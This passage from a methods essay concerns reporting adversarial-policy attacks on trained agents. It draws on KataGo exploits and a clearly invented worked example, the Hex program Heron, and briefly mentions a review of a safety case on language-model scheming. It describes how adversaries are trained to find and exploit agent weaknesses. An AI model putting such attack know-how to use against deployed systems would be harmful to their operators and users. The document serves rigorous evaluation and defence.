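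If an evaluator trains 50 adversaries and their win rates follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 46% to 54%. The tolerance interval, which covers 90% of adversaries with 95% confidence, runs from about 20% to 80%. With many more training runs, the confidence interval would shrink towards a single value, but the tolerance interval would settle at about 25% to 75%. The confidence interval helps when comparing the average strength of two attacks, while the tolerance interval is more useful for judging how strong the next adversary might be.

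Tolerance intervals that assume no bell curve need many runs. The chance that the range from the lowest to the highest of n results covers at least a share β of all possible results is

1 − nβ^(n−1) + (n − 1)β^n

Gleave and colleagues drew a band from the worst to the best of five adversaries. The probability that such a band covers at least 90% of the distribution of results (β = 0.9) is only 8%, so it is a poor guide to what most other runs would produce. Raising that probability to 95% takes 46 runs.

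Patterson and colleagues also show that a few runs can miss a rare outcome. In one simulated task, about 5% of the agents trained with a standard algorithm did very badly, and a sample of ten runs would include none of them about 60% of the time. Ten runs would be just as likely to miss an attack that succeeds in 5% of runs.

More recent work adds practices that would also be useful for reporting attacks. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes an "evidence card" stating what a study established, under which assumptions, and what remains unknown. Researchers would also list every component of the agent's reward and test how the results change when they vary the important weights. An adversary's reward needs the same disclosure, because a small change to it can change what the adversary learns. For example, the gift adversary in Go stopped stalling only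 after researchers penalised it for reaching the move limit.

*StructRL* (2026), a paper on a new learning method, shows how to document a stopping rule. Before each set of experiments, the researchers wrote a file that gave the task, random seeds, training budget, measures and decision rule. They stored the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file. They also list their departures from the plan, including a run that crashed for lack of memory and a specification they amended twice after failures. The checksum would be stronger evidence if an outside party had recorded it before the experiments, because researchers who hold both the file and its checksum could replace both.

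### Tests of language models

AI companies publish model reports, which describe a new model and how it was tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for the parts of these reports that cover benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. A reader gives the report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, counting only information in the report itself.

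For full marks, a report must state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the evaluators chose these thresholds before the test. In one example, a score below the 60% that novices achieve is strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has them, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. The reverse is true of attacks on a trained agent, where a high win rate is stronger evidence than a low one. An evaluator should therefore explain each threshold separately.

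Guidance from governments has concentrated on automated tests. In early 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on draft guidance for language models and AI agents (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. It does not cover adversarial testing, tests of agents or the interpretation of results. But it recommends that evaluators who refine a test as they go record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which is also useful when tuning an attack.

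### What the guidelines leave out

The table compares the four most detailed guides against the items an adversarial-policy report needs. A dash means the item is not among that guide's main recommendations.

| Item | Carlini and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim version and search | Release the exact model tested | – | – | Exact model version and active safeguards |
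| Access | Attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities | – | – | – |
| Algorithm | Every attack, with its settings and the reasons for them | – | Range of settings tried | Methods for drawing out the model's abilities |
| Total compute | Number of iterations | – | Number of training steps | – |
| Training runs | – | Distribution of scores across runs | Results of individual runs, usually more than five | Number of evaluation runs only |
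| Intervals | – | Bootstrap confidence interval | Confidence or tolerance interval | Some measure of uncertainty |
| Controls | Undefended models, known-weak models, random alterations | – | Rival algorithms with equal tuning | Human or other baseline, altered test conditions |
| Stopping rule | Doubling the iterations should not help | – | Training length suited to the question | – |
| Scope of claim | Stated threat model | – | – | Scores that rule an ability in or out, and results that would overturn the conclusion |

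An evaluator could follow all four and still omit several facts that matter for adversarial policies:

- how much search the victim and the adversary each use per move
- the total compute for the attack, including failed runs and discarded settings
- any earlier versions of the victim, or existing adversaries, that the attacker started from
- the rules and scoring of the game, including any changes from the victim's training

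These gaps arise partly because an adversarial-policy evaluation involves two trained agents. Carlini and colleagues mostly had in mind attacks that run in seconds or minutes, not attacks that must first be trained. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the agent being trained is the one being tested, as do Patterson and colleagues. An evaluator can apply their advice to the adversary, but must then describe the frozen victim separately. Andam and colleagues deal directly with trained attackers, but their two main requirements cover only the variety of attackers and the choice of summary measure.

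### Whether standard forms help

Supporters of standard forms want readers to be able to compare results. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of a model report often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a weak attempt to draw out its abilities. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that inconsistent reports leave essential questions unanswered. In the robot contests, for example, three studies reported very different win rates for the same attack in You Shall Not Pass. A common form listing the victim, software, settings and selection method would have helped readers find the cause.

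Results are harder to compare when evaluators use different forms, however, and the number of forms is growing. *EvalCards* appeared in November 2025, *Eval Factsheets* in December 2025 and *Evaluation Cards* in June 2026. All three offer a general format for documenting AI evaluations, but they reflect a disagreement about how strict a form should be. *Evaluation Cards* lets evaluators leave fields blank because a partial record is still useful. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the flexibility of templates as an open question among the international network's members. Optional fields make a form easier to adopt, but evaluators may leave out facts that weaken their claims, so the number of training runs should always be required in a report on a failed attack.

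Supporters also argue that fuller reporting exposes bad evaluations. Carlini and colleagues included each item on their checklist because it would have revealed flaws in several broken evaluations they knew of. This is good evidence that the items are relevant, but it does not show how often they catch new mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues add examples from other industries, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests. The Volkswagen example is less convincing, because a company that manipulates a test can also lie on a reporting form.

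Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their own checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and they know of strong defences that fail some items.

*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows that researchers can fill in a checklist without supplying the information it requires. A later revision of the paper includes answers to Carlini and colleagues' checklist. For the item on the threat model, the researchers list features that their defence lacks, such as an attack detector, and add that the model has no information about how the attacks work. They do not state the attacker's goals, knowledge or capabilities. For the item on whether the attacks had converged, they mention only one of the several attacks they used.

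The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives researchers a reason to answer "Yes" and justify it as best they can. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist. Answering "No" is generally not grounds for rejection, according to the form reproduced in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025). But according to the notes on reproducibility, as reproduced in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), reviewers will view a "No" unfavorably if the paper includes experiments.

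The same form can still produce useful answers. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* supports its "Yes" with the number of tuning trials, the numbers of seeds and where to find the search ranges. McCaslin and colleagues try to get such answers by asking narrow questions, such as whether someone independent reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two model reports with a draft of the criteria, then clarified the wording. For an attack, "How many training runs did you start, and how many finished?" is harder to answer without giving useful information than "Did you use enough seeds?"

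The amount of computation required is a more serious objection to some guidelines than to others. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU-days. Andam and colleagues used about 11,056 CPU-hours to test eight defences on one simulated body with a full set of attackers. A standard that required this much computation would exclude many evaluators, and NAAIMES leaves open whether less compute-intensive versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

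Reporting what the evaluator has already done takes far less work. McCaslin and colleagues designed their criteria to add little work beyond a rigorous evaluation, and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them. An evaluator who could do only one training run can say so in one line. Patterson and colleagues are stricter. They argue that a flawed experiment is not worth running just because the evaluator has the resources for it, and suggest choosing a question that fits those resources. With three training runs, an evaluator can reasonably look for one successful attack, but cannot establish that attacks rarely succeed.

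Evaluators can also allocate limited compute poorly. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for attacks and defences in reinforcement learning, uses 115,200 evaluation episodes but only three random seeds per setting. A form with separate fields for training runs and evaluation games would make this imbalance obvious.

### Publishing a working attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the defended model and the code for any new attack. Some of them had once spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing those defences. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also favours as much transparency as possible, so that other evaluators can repeat the work where feasible. But the Canadian institute would withhold some sensitive details, such as how to get round a model's safeguards, according to a summary by UK AISI.

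In Go, publishing an attack helped both attackers and defenders. Kellin Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games, and KataGo's developer used examples of it to train the program.

One argument for openness is that secrecy seldom lasts. Carlini and colleagues follow a long-standing security principle that a defence should still work when attackers know its design. This is a good reason to publish how a defence works, but it does not settle whether to publish a trained adversary. Publishing one gives attackers the part of the attack that takes the most compute. Beating the May 2024 KataGo network took only 293 more GPU-days when starting from an existing adversary.

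McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which adds a statement to the report. An evaluator who beats a robot or vehicle controller could handle the adversary's weights and the recorded games in the same way, while publishing the victim's version, the access level, the compute and the win counts. The independent body could replay the games to confirm the counts. The evaluator could also publish a checksum of the adversary's file so that, if the adversary is later released, readers can check that it is the one that played.

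The case for releasing everything is much stronger for a board game, where a loss does little harm. Failed adversaries are worth releasing too, because further training can make them effective, as it did against the May 2023 KataGo network. Where losing is dangerous, even a failed adversary should be treated with care because it could become effective.

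## A complete report worked through, including a null result

This example shows how all the necessary fields fit together in one report. The victim is Heron, a program that plays the board game Hex. Heron, its evaluators and their results are invented, but the comparisons with KataGo and other systems are real.

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. Draws are impossible. The players swap sides after every game, which makes the game value 50%. Heron's developers trained it for 10,000 GPU-days and offer it as a practice partner that also displays its estimate of who is winning.

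### The claim, the victim and the rules

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The attack described below, with 50 GPU-days per training run, does not produce an adversary that beats Heron. |
| Success level | An adversary succeeds if it wins at least half of 200 fresh games. The evaluators gave this level, the budget and the number of runs to an outside reviewer before training began. |
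| Victim | Heron checkpoint 212 (with the file's checksum), 4,096 visits per move, one search thread, default settings |
| Rules | 13-by-13 board; the second player may take over the first stone; no time limit |

The evaluators have to set the success level before they see results, because three wins in 1,000 games could otherwise be called a success or a failure. They chose 50% because a win rate clearly above the game value proves that Heron is exploitable. An adversary that won 20% of games would count as a failure, though that might be enough for someone who needs only an occasional win, so the report also gives the actual win rates.

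*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) proposes a 22-field template for reporting null results from attacks on a language model. One field is the smallest effect the test could reliably detect, chosen in advance. Heron's evaluators planned ten runs. If the attack works in 26% of runs, ten runs include at least one success 95% of the time. If it works in 10% of runs, all ten fail about a third of the time.

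The victim's entry lists a single checkpoint because weaknesses can differ between versions. Wang and colleagues found that their cyclic adversary also did well against a KataGo network from midway through training, but not against a much earlier one, even though the earlier network was far weaker.

The entry should also list any differences between the victim in the adversary's training games and the victim in the evaluation. Tseng and colleagues turned on the passing patch whenever an adversary trained against a victim with fewer than 100 visits, to keep the adversary from wasting its training on the passing attack. This was sensible, but readers need to know about it. Heron's evaluators changed only the number of visits.

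### The attack and its cost

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Access | Gray-box: the attackers could run Heron's network on any position but could not read its weights. They also used 12 earlier checkpoints that the developers had published. |
| Algorithm | Tree search with 600 visits per move, which predicts Heron's replies by sampling from Heron's network |
| Starting weights | Random, and different in each run |
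| Attacker search | 24 combinations of learning rate and curriculum, tried against Heron for 5 GPU-days each. The evaluators kept the one that got furthest through the practice opponents. |
| Compute, in V100 GPU-days | Ten runs: 500. Tuning: 120. Two crashed runs: 2. Positive control: 500. All evaluation games: 15. Total: 1,137. |

The ten runs used 5% as much compute as Heron's training, while the whole evaluation used 11.4%. Both figures are useful because each attempt takes 50 GPU-days with the settings already known, and starting from nothing also requires compute for tuning.

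In the compute entry, evaluators should state what the total leaves out, as Andam and colleagues did for their processor hours. Heron's evaluators note that their total omits some early experiments on a smaller board, for which they kept no records.

Andam and colleagues also observe that earlier evaluators often did not report which attacker settings they had tuned or which values they had tried. Readers then cannot tell whether an attack failed because of a poor learning rate. Heron's evaluators tuned the attack on Heron itself, because the best settings for one victim are often poor for another.

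Random starting weights represent an attacker with no earlier adversary to build on. If the evaluators had started from an existing adversary, they would have had to include its training in the total, as Tseng and colleagues do.

How much the adversary searches also needs testing. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the cyclic adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and Wang and colleagues found that more search did not help and may have hurt. A failed attack is therefore worth repeating with both less and more search for the adversary.

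### Runs, games and controls

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Runs | Twelve started. Two stopped within a day because a machine failed, and the evaluators replaced them using new seeds. Ten finished. |
| Selection | Each run saved ten checkpoints, which played 50 games each. The one with the most wins played 200 fresh games. The best of the ten resulting adversaries then played another 1,000. |
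| Results | No run succeeded. In the 200-game tests, one adversary won two games and the others won one or none. In its 1,000 fresh games, the best adversary won three (0.3%; 95% Clopper–Pearson interval 0.06% to 0.87%). No two games were identical. |
| Positive control | The developers trained a copy of Heron to misjudge one pattern at the edge of the board, without telling the evaluators which. The same attack succeeded in 9 of 10 runs against this copy, at the same visits, access, budget and success level. |
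| Other opponents | Random moves won 0 of 1,000 games against Heron, the previous release won 310, and an identical copy won 496. |

The best adversary's win rate fell from 1% in the games used to select it to 0.3% in fresh ones. Selection favours lucky adversaries, so a drop like this is normal. As another safeguard against luck, Tseng and colleagues preferred to keep checkpoints of a defended program if the ones just before and after had also done well.

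Each count needs a stated unit. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, a language model made by Anthropic. The card reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, so a reader can work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to users. Kaur also warns against counting each step of an adaptive attack as a separate trial. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. Similarly, the thousands of practice games within one of Heron's training runs count as one attempt to find a weakness.

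Kaur points out that, besides a positive control, a reader needs to know how often the attack succeeds when there is no flaw to find. Suppose one attack beats 90% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones, while another beats 90% of flawed systems and 85% of sound ones. A single failure of the first attack is stronger evidence of soundness than five failures of the second. This matters less in Hex, because no opponent can average more than 50% against a perfect player, so an adversary that wins by a clear margin has found a real weakness.

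### Learning curves, lost games and released materials

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Learning curves | No checkpoint won more than 2 of its 50 games against Heron. Eight runs made no further progress through the practice opponents after 35 GPU-days. Two were still progressing at the end. |
| Stopping rule | Every run stops at 50 GPU-days. |
| Lost games | Two club players reviewed Heron's three losses to the best adversary. In two of them, Heron left a gap that both reviewers would have closed. In the third, neither found a clear mistake. |
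| Released materials | Code, settings, training logs, all ten adversaries and every evaluation game |

Two runs were still progressing, so 50 GPU-days may not have been enough. The evaluators could extend them, but should then report the result separately, because the original plan covered only 50 GPU-days.

A published learning curve should mark each change to the victim used in training, since a badly timed change can look like a failed attack. In one of Tseng and colleagues' attacks on KataGo, the adversary's win rate collapsed after about 700 GPU-days, when the curriculum raised the victim from 128 to 256 visits too early. The win rate recovered after they returned the victim to 128 visits. In another attack, a script estimated the win rate from an unrepresentative sample of games and raised the visits too soon.

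The lost games are the best starting point for a further attack. Heron's evaluators returned to the two positions where Heron had left a gap and had it choose a move 100 times in each. It closed the gap 94 times in one and 97 times in the other, so it rarely makes the mistake even in these positions. An opponent who could steer the game into many such positions might still win often.

The report also has to identify who reviewed the games. Tseng and colleagues' standard of human robustness can refer to amateurs, experts or professionals, and it includes only moves that the person would make for a good reason. Some Go beginners rush to capture stones that are already lost, which wastes moves but can accidentally block an attack. They stop doing this as they improve.

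Released code should run without the evaluators' help. Andam and colleagues found that saved agents from earlier work on robustness loaded only in their original software, which relied on versions of the MuJoCo simulator that nobody maintains any more. Some features described in papers were missing from the code, and a mistake in one program had spread to later ones built on it. Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by packaging their code with everything it needs to run. They also put their adversary on a public Go server for a month, where other people confirmed that it could beat Go programs and that novices could beat it.

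### What each number supports

| Number | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 runs | Another run of the same attack has less than about a 26% chance of success (one-sided 95% limit). | Other algorithms and longer runs |
| 50 GPU-days per run | The result covers attackers who spend up to 0.5% of Heron's training compute on a run. | An attacker who spends 5% on a single run |
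| 3 of 1,000 games | The best adversary's true win rate is between 0.06% and 0.87%. | How exploitable Heron is |
| 9 of 10 control runs | The attack finds this planted flaw in at least 55% of runs (95% interval 55% to 99.7%). | Flaws of other kinds |
| 4,096 visits | The result applies to Heron with this much search. | Heron with less search |

Reporting only that the attackers used 5% of Heron's training compute would suggest a deeper search than they made. Ten short runs cannot replace one long run if a weakness takes a long time to find. By the later estimate, the cyclic adversary needed about 0.8% of KataGo's training compute before it could beat the 2022 network even when that network played without search. Ten runs stopped at 0.5% each would probably all have failed. At 3.5%, the single long run was winning most of its games against the network playing with 4,096 visits.

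The positive control does not remove this doubt, because it shows only that 50 GPU-days is enough to find one planted flaw. But if Heron and the flawed copy were equally easy to attack, a split as extreme as 0 of 10 against 9 of 10 would arise by chance about once in 8,400 evaluations. The evaluation is therefore strong evidence that Heron resists this attack better than the flawed copy does.

The three wins in 1,000 don't measure Heron's strength. An identical copy of Heron wins about half its games against Heron, so the ten runs missed far better opponents.

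### Three wordings of the null result

The overstated version is short:

> The agent is robust.

A version that is too vague to use sounds more careful:

> Extensive testing revealed no significant weaknesses.

The defensible version is longer, because it includes the conditions:

> Ten training runs of one gray-box attack failed to produce an adversary that wins half its games against Heron checkpoint 212 at 4,096 visits. Each run used 50 GPU-days, 0.5% of the compute used to train Heron. The best adversary won 3 of 1,000 fresh games (95% interval 0.06% to 0.87%). The same attack succeeded in 9 of 10 runs against a copy of Heron with a known flaw. A longer run or a different attack might still find a weakness.

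These are the words that change:

| Original words | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent" | "Heron checkpoint 212 at 4,096 visits" | A different checkpoint or amount of search makes a different victim. |
| "is" | "failed to produce" | The present tense also covers attacks that nobody has tried. |
| "robust" | "an adversary that wins half its games" | Readers can judge for themselves whether this level is low enough. |
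| "Extensive" | "Ten training runs", "each using 50 GPU-days" | Readers can compare the effort with that of other evaluations. |
| "testing" | "one gray-box attack" | A thousand games against random moves would also be testing. |
| "revealed no" | "won 3 of 1,000 fresh games" | Heron lost three games, two of them after mistakes that people would avoid. |
| "significant" | "95% interval 0.06% to 0.87%" | The word could mean large, important or unlikely to be due to chance. |
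| "weaknesses" | "failed to produce an adversary" | The attack looked for ways to make Heron lose, and for no other fault. |

The defensible version contains some words that have no equivalent in the others. "Each" makes clear that the 50 GPU-days are not the total. "Best" shows that the evaluators chose this adversary from ten, and "fresh" shows that they did not reuse the games they had used to choose it. "Same" makes the control relevant, because a stronger attack on the flawed copy would not show what the weaker attack on Heron could find.

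The defensible version includes its last sentence because readers tend to take a failed search as a sign of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that failing to identify risks does not mean they are low, particularly when the testers have limited access or resources. Heron's evaluators had neither its weights nor enough compute for a long run.

Vague wording is common even where evaluators have exact counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on the safety of leading AI models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

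### "No exploit found" and "plays as intended"

This result would not support a broader claim by Heron's developers that it plays as intended. For a practice partner, that means making sound moves in ordinary positions and giving students trustworthy estimates of who is winning. The attack tested neither, because the adversary's reward depended only on who won and would be the same even if Heron's estimates were badly wrong.

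An agent can also withstand an attack for reasons unrelated to what it has learned about the game. For example, the patched KataGo's network had learned nothing new, but the agent withstood the passing adversary because its code blocked the losing pass.

The claim that an agent plays as intended therefore needs other kinds of evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a language model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. The review criticises the company for relying almost entirely on tests of behaviour. In traditional safety engineering, it notes, a claim that a dangerous fault is absent rests on six kinds of evidence. For Heron, they might be:

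- Formal analysis: on a board small enough for a computer to solve, compare Heron's moves and estimates with perfect play.
- Testing: have Hex teachers choose ordinary positions and check Heron's moves and estimates in them.
- Operational experience: collect games and complaints from people who practise with Heron.
- Design rationale: explain why its training should produce trustworthy estimates as well as wins.
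- Process assurance: keep records of the reward, the training data and every change to them.
- Independent assessment: have someone with no stake in Heron review all of this.

That would be a lot of work for a Hex program, and the review dealt with much more serious failures. But Heron's developers need at least a written definition of "as intended" and tests based on it.

None of these kinds of evidence is enough alone. KataGo had years of operational experience, since many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their attacks.

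Looking inside the network can help explain a fault once someone has found it. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions, one with a ring of stones and the other identical except for one stone changed to break the ring. The activity was similar up to the network's 25th layer, but differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training KataGo to resist the attack changed its activity in the same channels. This is good evidence that those channels are involved in the mistake, but the researchers needed a successful attack to know where to look.

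### Rewriting the claim when the evidence is weaker

Suppose that Heron's evaluators had only a transfer attack, using ten adversaries that beat the previous release. The claim becomes:

> Ten adversaries that had beaten Heron's previous release did not beat checkpoint 212 without further training. The best won 3 of 1,000 fresh games. Nobody trained an adversary against checkpoint 212, so the result does not show how hard it is to attack.

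The win count is the same, but the evaluators can no longer report the 26% limit or describe the result as resistance to a 50-GPU-day attack, because both claims depend on training the adversary against Heron itself. The KataGo network of May 2024 also beat the existing adversaries, then lost most of its games to a retrained adversary.

With two runs instead of ten, the claim becomes:

> Two training runs of the attack, each using 50 GPU-days, failed to produce an adversary that wins half its games. An attack that works in three runs out of four would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time, so this result is preliminary.

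With two failed runs instead of ten, the upper limit on the next run's chance of success rises from 26% to 78%. Two runs could easily both get stuck on a poor strategy. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this happened to three of their nine adversaries when they alternately attacked and retrained KataGo. If each run has a one-in-three chance of getting stuck, independently of the others, two runs will both get stuck 11% of the time, and ten runs will all get stuck about once in 59,000 evaluations. Ten runs would all get stuck more often than that if they shared a fault, such as a poor curriculum.

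If the attack also fails in all ten runs against the flawed copy, the claim becomes:

> The attack failed in ten runs against Heron and in ten runs against a copy of Heron with a known flaw. The evaluation is inconclusive and gives almost no evidence that Heron is robust.

This result is mainly about the attack. The evaluators can improve the attack until it beats the flawed copy, but they must then repeat all ten runs against Heron and report the first attempt as well. They should also check the improved attack on a new flawed copy, since they will have tuned it on the old one.

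### Wording a successful attack

Now suppose that one of the ten runs had produced an adversary that won 720 of 1,000 fresh games. An enthusiastic evaluator might write:

> An attack costing 0.5% of Heron's training compute breaks the program.

The figure covers only the run that succeeded. Finding this adversary also took the nine failed runs, the tuning and the two crashed runs, for a total of 622 GPU-days, or 6.2%. "Breaks" suggests that Heron always loses, and "the program" covers every checkpoint and setting. A defensible version would be:

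> One of ten training runs, each using 50 GPU-days, produced an adversary that beat Heron checkpoint 212 at 4,096 visits in 720 of 1,000 fresh games (95% interval 69% to 75%). Heron therefore falls at least 19 percentage points short of perfect play. The search took 622 GPU-days, including tuning and failed runs. A club player who loses to Heron and had never seen the adversary's games beat the adversary in nine games out of ten.

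The club player's wins suggest that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in Heron rather than simply playing better Hex. Without those games, the evaluators could claim only that Heron is exploitable. They also have to report that only one of the ten runs succeeded, because readers might otherwise expect every run to work. The 95% interval for the attack's success rate is 0.3% to 44.5%.

An adversary that won 510 of 1,000 games would reach the agreed success level, but the interval for its win rate would run from about 48% to 54%, and an identical copy of Heron would do as well. A defensible report would say that the adversary reached the success level but the evaluation did not establish that Heron is exploitable.

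A claim that an attack works on other victims needs its own win rates. Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that their attack transfers to other superhuman Go programs without further training. Their adversary played two such programs and won only about 5% of its games. Even a few wins are remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, but a reader of the abstract could easily expect it to win most games.

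### What would void the claim

Heron's report lists changes that put an agent outside the scope of the null result: a new checkpoint, a different number of visits or search threads, another board size or set of rules, and an attacker who has the weights. After any of these changes, the result is still true of the setup that was tested, but the developers can no longer cite it as evidence about the agent in use.

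The evaluators should withdraw or correct the claim if they discover any of the following:

- The victim in the evaluation games was not the checkpoint or configuration named in the report.
- A software fault kept the adversary from receiving its reward, or from using its search properly.
- Many of the 1,000 games were copies of each other.
- The evaluators left out a run, or stopped one early because of its results.
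- The evaluators had tuned the attack on the flawed copy, or knew which flaw to look for.

If another team later repeats the attack and one of its ten runs succeeds, the overall record is one in 20. That is consistent with the 26% limit, but a single adversary that reliably wins more than half its games proves that Heron has a weakness. The developers should then cite the positive result instead of the null result. If someone succeeds with a different attack or a larger budget, the defensible wording remains true, but it is no longer a reason for confidence in Heron.

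### Indispensable and desirable fields

Some fields are essential for a null result but less important for a success, or the other way round.

| Field | Null result | Successful attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and success level, set beforehand | Indispensable | Desirable | Evaluators could otherwise choose a level that makes the attack fail. A high win rate is informative without one. |
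| Victim checkpoint, visits and rules | Indispensable | Indispensable | They determine which agent the result is about. |
| Access | Indispensable | Indispensable | A failure with little access may not hold for an attacker with more. |
| Algorithm and starting weights | Indispensable | Indispensable | They determine which attack failed, or what others need to repeat a success. |
| Attacker search | Indispensable | Desirable | Poor settings can explain a failure but not a win. |
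| Compute for each run and in total | Indispensable | Indispensable | A short run can miss a weakness, and a total without failed runs makes an attack look cheap. |
| Runs and selection | Indispensable | Indispensable | Omitted runs distort the success rate, and reused games inflate the best win rate. |
| Games and intervals | Indispensable | Indispensable | Readers can recalculate an interval from the counts, but cannot recover the counts from "rarely". |
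| Positive control | Indispensable | Desirable | A failure means little if the attack also misses known flaws. A win already shows that the attack works. |
| Stopping rule | Indispensable | Desirable | Evaluators could otherwise stop just before an attack begins to work. |
| Learning curves | Desirable | Desirable | They help readers judge whether more training would change the result. |
| How the lost games look to a person | Desirable | Indispensable | They help to separate a specific weakness from an adversary that simply plays better. |
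| Released materials | Desirable | Game records indispensable | Others need to confirm the wins. Where release is dangerous, an independent body can do so. |
| Scope and what would void the claim | Indispensable | Indispensable | Developers may otherwise cite the result for an agent that nobody tested. |

An evaluator who lacks the resources for a positive control or for more than one training run can still publish a null result if the report includes this limitation beside the result. The wording then has to be as weak as in the versions for two runs or a failed control. Most of the other essential fields need only a line or two, because the evaluator already has the information.
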